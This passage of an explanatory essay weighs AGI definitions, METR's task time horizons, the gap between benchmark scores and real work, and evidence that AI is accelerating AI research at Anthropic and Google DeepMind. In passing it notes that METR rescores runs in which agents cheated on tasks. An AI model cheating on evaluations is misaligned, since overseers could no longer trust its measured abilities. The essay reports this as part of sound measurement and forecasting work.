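| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models earned their four points for retrieval by recalling ideas quickly, and got none for avoiding false statements.

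In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still showed GPT-5's 57% as the latest result on their website. If Astra is no worse than GPT-5 at anything, it scores at least 57%. GPT-5 lost three reasoning points on discovering hidden rules, which the ARC-AGI-3 games require, so Astra plausibly gains those points and scores at least 60%. If it still can't store long-term memories, it can't score above 90%. On these assumptions, Astra scores roughly between 60% and 90% and is not an AGI.

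The upper limit depends on whether saved notes count as memory. Some of the memory tests are ordinary requests that an agent with good notes could handle, such as summarising the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it yesterday. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long records and search tools as ways of compensating for a missing ability, and suggest that a real memory might work by adjusting the network's weights as the system learns. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a related ambiguity in the definition, which doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

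Adding up the points also hides weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent, however many points it earned elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the average. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scores zero by this method because it scored zero on storing memories. If it had scored just 1% there, its geometric mean would be about 39%, so this method is too sensitive to the weakest result. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, since a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

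### Words and facts

The same model therefore gets different verdicts:

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad and strong abilities, judged as we judge people | Yes |
| DeepMind, Level 1 | Yes |
| DeepMind, Level 2 | Depends on the share of tasks, and on missing measurements |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: all ten abilities | No, unless notes count as memory and the other gaps have closed |
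| HLMI or transformative AGI | No, since both include physical work |

Much of this disagreement is about words. Chen and colleagues compare models with an individual person, who may be poor at most professions, whereas DeepMind's higher levels compare them with people skilled in each task. Nobody is both a good tax lawyer and a good film editor, so a standard that requires both exceeds what any one human can do. Judah Goldfeder (2026), Yann LeCun and their colleagues go further and argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, which makes it a poor model of generality. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's response to the *Nature* commentary, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, which machines have reached in only one sense.

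Saying that AGI is already here means little if the standard is very weak. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester judges that Astra meets the first of the four stages of AGI it defined in August 2025. Defining the criteria beforehand was good practice, but a system can reach the first stage by working within one specific domain under close supervision, which is hardly what most people mean by "general".

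Even if everyone adopted one definition, people would still disagree about whether Astra can finish a month-long project, identify when it is likely to be wrong, or learn an office job over half a year of use. People can investigate these questions, and the answers don't depend on what the system is called.

### A high probability and a low one

A person can be nearly certain that AGI already exists on a weak definition and still think a stronger kind is unlikely to arrive soon. For example, someone could consistently be 95% sure that Astra has general intelligence in the sense of Chen and colleagues and give transformative AGI a 2% chance of existing by 2030. Any system that met the stronger standard would also meet the weaker one, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, but it can be as low as the evidence about robots, costs and factories warrants.

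It is also reasonable to deny that AGI is already here and think that dramatic change may come soon. Todd denied that AGI existed in early 2026, but gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029, which might lead to fully general AI soon afterwards. Todd therefore expects more dramatic change than someone who agrees with Chen and colleagues but thinks progress is about to stall.

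The announcements of September 2026 should hardly affect a forecast of transformative AGI. Astra's test results are evidence about what may come next, but a forecaster who has already accounted for them would count them twice by raising the estimate again because Brockman and Huang called the model an AGI. The announcements also do not refute Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4%, which was for transformative AGI, not for anything Brockman or Huang described.

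## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

People who expect AGI within a few years mostly agree with people who don't about how well AI does on tests. They disagree about what the scores imply for ordinary work, where instructions are vague, employees know things nobody has written down, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was good. An AI that completes a week-long programming test might be close to doing a programmer's job, or it might be good mainly at the kinds of tasks people can turn into tests.

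### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of this dispute concerns METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can take a human and still be completed by an AI at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. The average time of the people who succeed becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR rescores any run in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates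 the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. For example, if h is 16 hours and s is 1, the agent has an 89% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore four hours.

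A 16-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and an agent is typically several times faster on the ones it completes. A 50% time horizon describes the agent's overall success rate on tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

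The people METR times also come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would, and somebody who already knew the project would need less time. So an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in an experienced employee's job. METR also cautions that time horizons differ greatly between fields and that most jobs involve other people and goals no computer can score. In its follow-up research, AI success rates fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

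### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubled every seven months.

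The rate of growth is better established than the lengths themselves. Long tasks are expensive to time, and when METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The upper end of the error bar for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older collection. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the tasks.

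ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how much uncertainty about human times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were consistently slower or faster than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ, every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The correct figure for a model with a time horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Such an error would not change the doubling time because it multiplies old and new results by the same number.

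A factor of 2.3 also makes little difference to a forecast, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months it changes the date at which AI reaches any given task length by only about four months. However, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth rate would be higher than the chart shows.

All this concerns tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the weakness to training, because reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined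 or slow to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

Two such tasks are too few to show how far behind the models are, and research ideas have no answer key, so the result depends on the graders. But designing a useful test is an ordinary part of AI research, so the weakness matters directly for the superhuman AI researcher, which has to match the best people in research taste as well as in programming.

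### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Technology writer Ramez Naam reports a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared time horizons from tests with the lengths of task that AI handles in real research at OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the time horizons from tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

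Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. He gives this as 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are less informative than the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare the best model with whatever models the companies' staff were using.

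An 80% time horizon of twelve minutes is compatible with what OpenAI has published, though the two seem to conflict at first. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement concerns what agents can do when somebody has defined the task well, whereas an 80% time horizon depends on how often they fail across everything people ask of them.

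In ordinary work, an agent may fail at a short task because the request was unclear or because it lacked some fact about the project, and it may succeed at a long task because the work was routine. Task length then predicts success less well, so the curve is flatter. The table uses the curve's formula to show how much this can matter, comparing two invented sets of tasks on which an agent has the same 50% time horizon of 16 hours.

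| Length of task | Chance of success, tidy tests (s = 1) | Chance of success, messy work (s = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% | 85% |
| 30 minutes | 97% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 36% |

The 80% time horizon is four hours on the tests but only 30 minutes in the messy work, although the agent is more likely to finish a 64-hour job in the messy work. Impossible requests also shorten the 80% time horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With s at 1, this cuts the 80% time horizon from four hours to one hour. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent cannot reach 80% overall, however short the tasks are. Naam's critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks, and he answers them in an addendum.

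The comparison has other weaknesses. Naam estimated his test figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, rather than taking them from METR's measurements. Many of his estimates lie in the range where METR had the least reliable data. The test and work figures may also measure human time differently, because METR times people who are new to a task, while employees know their own projects. If, for illustration, an employee took a quarter as long as a newcomer, that alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to about 8. Redwood Research's estimate implies a far smaller gap, with the length for ordinary work at AI companies a half or a third of the length on METR's standard tests.

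The companies' own documents support his general picture better than his exact ratios. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) studies how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. These records come from a workplace rather than a standard set of tasks, and Faisal reports that they show the same weakness on work that needs judgement. In September OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

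Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but people remained involved, and it found no significant acceleration of the whole process. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Dividing METR's results by 33 therefore wouldn't reliably give AI's real ability. But the direction of the difference is believable, because several kinds of evidence support it. In an early example, Epoch AI looked at simple computer tasks, such as changing a setting in a program. People took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time. The best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time, even though they could already do some programming tasks that take people an hour.

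Naam also claims, more importantly for forecasts, that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If the two grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would only be a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, but the gap keeps widening if the internal figure grows more slowly.

Four months is a short time in which to tell whether test results carry over to ordinary work. METR's trend predicts slightly more than a doubling in that time, and a change in the mix of requests could hide much of it. OpenAI says its researchers now give agents increasingly complex work. If people hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, the agents will fail about as often as before.

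### Studies of people at work

Most people work with AI, correcting it and deciding what to do next, whereas METR's tests give an agent a task and leave it alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment closer to ordinary use. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

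Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people given Fable 5 were better programmers. The experiment also shows that a newer model's advantage can persist when a person is in charge. But it covers only one task, and a computer can measure how fast a program runs, so it provides little evidence about work that needs judgement. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much AI helps compared with using no AI.

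In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of ability. This is good evidence that high test scores don't guarantee acceptable work. The models could still be useful, since a draft that falls short of that standard may save an employee most of a day.

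The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had paid people to do, such as designing products, editing video and analysing data, and asked whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version. When they published the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, even though models were earning high marks in many examinations. That score no longer describes the agents of late 2026, which are much better at using a computer and at long tasks.

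Studies of whole companies and markets give a different kind of evidence, because they count what people produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a large increase in bad code. But developers can meet such a target partly by dividing the same work into smaller changes.

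According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

These numbers could arise even if AI writes good code. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or 77% of the original time, which allows about 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases could rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test the program and deal with users. The 36% is chosen to fit the numbers, but the example shows that a large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain in finished products.

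National figures show even less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy would surely look different if machines did most intellectual work, so the figure is strong evidence that AI is not yet used on that scale.

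The lack of a visible rise in productivity growth is weak evidence about what the best models can do. If 3% of all working hours went on tasks that AI does in half the time, the saving would be 1.5% of hours. Spread over three years, that would add half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is easy to miss among normal year-to-year variation.

### Flattering tests, slow organisations and the cost of checking

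One explanation for the gap is that tests overstate the models' abilities. Test designers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks. The results on METR's judgement tasks and on Epoch's real work support this explanation, because neither depends on how quickly companies adopt AI.

If it is right, anyone who extrapolates from test scores should expect AGI later than the scores suggest, but how much later depends on the rate of growth. If Naam's internal figure of 12 minutes is correct, it would have to grow 200-fold, or 7.6 doublings, to reach a 40-hour working week at 80% success. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take a little over two years, until early 2029. At a hypothetical rate of one doubling a year, it would take until 2034. A delay until 2029 greatly lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 but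 hardly affects the chance by 2035, while a delay until 2034 lowers both.

Slow adaptation explains the national statistics better than it explains the companies' internal records. Factories took time to reorganise around electricity, and most firms have barely begun to reorganise around AI agents. But OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the day, often several at once, and have better access to the models than anyone else. If their agents still need a great deal of help, unfamiliarity can't be the main reason.

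If productivity figures are disappointing because organisations are slow to adapt, they should barely change anyone's credence that AGI will exist by some date. But they should lower the chance of transformative AGI by that date, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count AGI as transformative only if it is in use on a large scale. Slow adaptation would do less to delay a superhuman AI researcher, because a single company can build one and use it internally.

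The time spent checking AI's work may explain more of the evidence from software than either of these. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends 5 minutes describing the job and 20 minutes checking the result, and does the job by hand if the result is wrong.

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Does the person check? | Average time per job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 37 minutes | 1.6 times |
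| 5% | Yes | 28 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 1% | No | 5.6 minutes | 10.7 times |

Cutting the AI's error rate from 20% to 5% is a large improvement, but it saves the person only nine minutes. The big gain comes when people trust the results enough to stop checking every one. Productivity might therefore rise slowly for years while the models improve quickly, and then jump. If so, modest productivity gains in 2026 are only weak evidence that AGI is far away.

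A low average error rate doesn't make it safe to skip checking, because people need to know which answers are likely to be wrong. A mistake in a bank's software can cost far more than redoing an hour's work. An AI that could reliably check itself, or check another AI, would remove most of this bottleneck. Computers can already check formal proofs and many programs, but METR's results suggest that models can't yet check research plans or philosophical arguments well. A cautious reader would therefore give a higher probability to AI that automates the measurable parts of AI research by 2028 than to AI that does the full range of intellectual work by then.

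## Whether progress will keep its pace or speed up

Kokotajlo and Erdil are looking at the same AI systems, but their forecasts of when machines will overtake people are years apart, largely because they disagree about how fast those systems will improve. Anyone who extends a trend such as METR's assumes that its causes will continue. Progress could instead slow if chips or ideas run short, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

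### Chips, algorithms, data and people

Developers improve AI by training it with more computing power, finding better algorithms, collecting better data and hiring more people to do this work. Computing power and algorithms multiply each other. If a new algorithm reaches the same level of ability with a third of the computing power, a company that adopts it gains as much as if it had tripled its chips. Researchers call the product effective compute:

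effective compute = computing power used in training × efficiency of the algorithms

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, but Epoch AI expects that pace to slow.

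Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. The usual measure is how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was a threefold gain in efficiency a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, gives a sixfold gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16-fold to 60-fold. It measures how quickly later models match an earlier one with less computing power. The result depends heavily on a few earlier models, such as Grok 3, whose makers seem to have used enormous computing power to compensate for inefficient algorithms, so it is a poor guide to how fast the best algorithms improve.

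Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. By his account, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. If so, outside estimates of algorithmic progress may be too low, because developers reached the same abilities with less computing power than outsiders assumed. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

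Some algorithmic gains come from a few large changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the transformer, which replaced an older network design in 2017 and 2018, and a 2022 correction to how developers set up large training runs. Reasoning models are a more recent change. Since the first one appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of ability has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

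OpenAI's records suggest that different stages of training have driven progress at different times. In November 2026 the company published how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the resulting curve is an artefact of the measurement.

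### What could slow first

Growth in computing power is the most likely to slow first, because it depends on money, factories and electricity. If AI chips took 1% of the world's economic output, to use an invented figure, and that share doubled every year, it would reach 64% after six years, so spending would have to stop growing that fast well before then. Better chips give more computing power for the same money, but manufacturers need years to build the factories that make them. Growth in the computing power of chips sold has fallen by more than half since 2023.

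If computing power for training grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and algorithms account for about two-thirds of the doublings. If computing power for training then stopped growing and nothing else changed, progress would continue at about two-thirds of its usual pace. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs. If the shortage of computing power also halved the rate at which algorithms improved, progress would fall to about a third of its usual pace.

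Data could also run short, because developers have already used much of the good text that is easy to collect. In programming and mathematics, models can instead practise on problems with checkable answers, but records of robots at work or of long business projects accumulate slowly. A data shortage would therefore be more likely to delay AI in robotics and long business projects than in AI research.

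Research labour is the one input that AI could supply in large amounts. Companies can hire only so many good researchers a year. Cotra notes that the number of researchers and the amount of computing power used to grow fast enough, together, to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If AI adds labour much faster than hiring does, progress in algorithms could speed up even while growth in chips slows.

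### The feedback argument

The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in a 1964 paper, which jefftk (2026) revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

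The conclusion needs a further assumption, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' contribution to research, progress slows even though the machines keep getting better.

Economists and AI forecasters describe this balance with a number called r, the returns to research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

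r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of the inputs to research

If r is 2, algorithms double in efficiency twice each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 0.5, they double once for every two doublings of research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the company gets no more chips. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it has. The next doubling of efficiency therefore takes less time than the last one if it needs less than twice as much research. In this model it needs 2^(1/r) times as much, so

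time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has also doubled by then, so the next doubling takes 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research, so even with twice the workforce it takes twice as long. The table starts from an assumed six months for the first doubling.

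| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 15 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 2 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 7½ years | Over 500 years |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 2, that takes under two years with no extra chips. Progress is quick at first and then slows for a long time if r is 0.5. The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1, because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months. At some point the algorithms must approach the best that the hardware allows, and r must fall.

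The threshold of 1 also assumes that research needs only labour. If experiments matter as much as labour, and the company has a fixed amount of computing power for them, doubling the AI workforce multiplies the amount of research by only √2, or about 1.4. The threshold then rises from 1 to 2. At an r of 2, progress keeps a steady pace instead of exploding, because each doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last and the company does 1.4 times as much. The threshold would fall again if more efficient algorithms also reduced the computing power that experiments need, as many of them probably would.

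### Which side of the threshold

Outsiders can't measure r well, because they don't know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies or how fast research inputs grow. Suppose, for illustration, that inputs triple each year. Then r is about 1.6 if algorithms become six times as efficient each year, but only 1 if they become three times as efficient. The older and newer estimates of algorithmic progress therefore lead to different answers about whether research would speed itself up.

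Davidson considers a reason such estimates may be too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time, makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers the design and then trains with a thousand times more computing power, it will credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm. But during an intelligence explosion, computing power would grow far more slowly than algorithms improved, so the company would get much less of that gain.

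He thinks the correction is small in practice, because he guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's, and computing power doesn't grow a thousandfold in a year. In another invented case, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the computing power of its 2025 model and finds that the old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the 2026 model's computing power to match the result. If it had tested the new algorithms with the 2025 model's computing power, the gain would have been 2.5-fold.

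In Davidson's example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. If the threshold were 1, an r of 2 would stay above it, but an r of 1.3 would fall to about 1.0. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to determine the size of the correction.

### Why staff must speed up more than progress does

The 1.7-fold faster progress that Lifland and colleagues estimate for Anthropic is a much larger effect than making its staff 1.7 times as productive. A simple version of Cotra's reasoning shows how much larger. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, and suppose that labour and experiments matter equally in finding them. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, then

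pace of progress = (1 − s) + s × √(labour uplift)

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts s at perhaps 60% to 80%. If staff are 1.7 times as productive, the square root of that uplift is 1.3, and progress is only about 1.2 times as fast as before. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, staff would have to be between 3.5 and 4.7 times as productive.

The loss is even greater if AI speeds up only part of the staff's work. The same essay estimates that using AI to make engineering 1.6 times as fast would raise the overall pace by only 15% to 20%, because researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results.

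Cotra's estimate of about 10x is higher than the formula gives, because the uplift has to keep growing as the easy discoveries run out. She compares an uplift of that size to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by adding staff, no matter how many people it hired, because ten people don't think ten times as fast as one.

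### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

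Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

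When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding further unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models make it harder to believe that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos Preview and then carried on at the old pace, as someone could argue from the released models alone.

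In Epoch AI's public scores, the size of any speed-up depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. It then rose about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks later and scored slightly lower, the ratio falls to 1.4.

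Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike temperature, AI ability has no natural unit, so one more point on a scale may not always mean the same amount of improvement. If the length of the tasks a model can do grows from one hour to two, four and eight hours over equal periods, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerating when measured in hours. Whether AI progress has sped up therefore depends on the measure used.

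### How much of it was AI

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the central figure, AI was then adding 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7 times the old pace, which matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI's share were the same, AI would be adding only about 0.3, and the formula above would require a labour uplift of roughly 2 to 2.4 instead of 3.5 to 4.7.

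The 80% is a judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff's 12x figure came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

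Progress has also sped up this much before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. One good research direction can therefore nearly double the pace. This means the public test scores can't establish METR's explanation, but it isn't a reason to reject that explanation, since METR saw internal evidence about causes.

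Readers can't check that internal evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers don't have the data they would need to estimate r. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That explanation is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important part of the case.

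Bot Mutiny notes two other complications. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. One member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

The gap between private and public information had already mattered in the summer. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

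METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a weaker claim than saying r is above the threshold, since diminishing returns might appear only later.

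### Google DeepMind's steady pace

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October report found no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

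In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. He meant AI helping to build its successors.

The two statements can both be true. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research each year just to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying the extra research. AI would then be a major cause of the gains even though progress hadn't sped up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about work done after the period covered in October.

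Differences in measurement could explain part of the contrast with Anthropic. Each company has its own index, and a single above-trend model can't show whether the trend has changed. A 1.3-fold acceleration would also be hard to detect within a year, because an index that normally rises 14 points would rise about 18, and Epoch AI's error bars for the best models are about three points either way. Someone also has to judge whether a good result came from more chips or from researchers who used AI to make better use of them.

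Epoch AI's public scores use the same scale for every company, and they suggest that the difference was partly real. They give the best score of each company's released models:

| Company | Late November 2025 | Early August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
| OpenAI | 150.3 | 161.7 | 11.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 154.6 | 1.5 |

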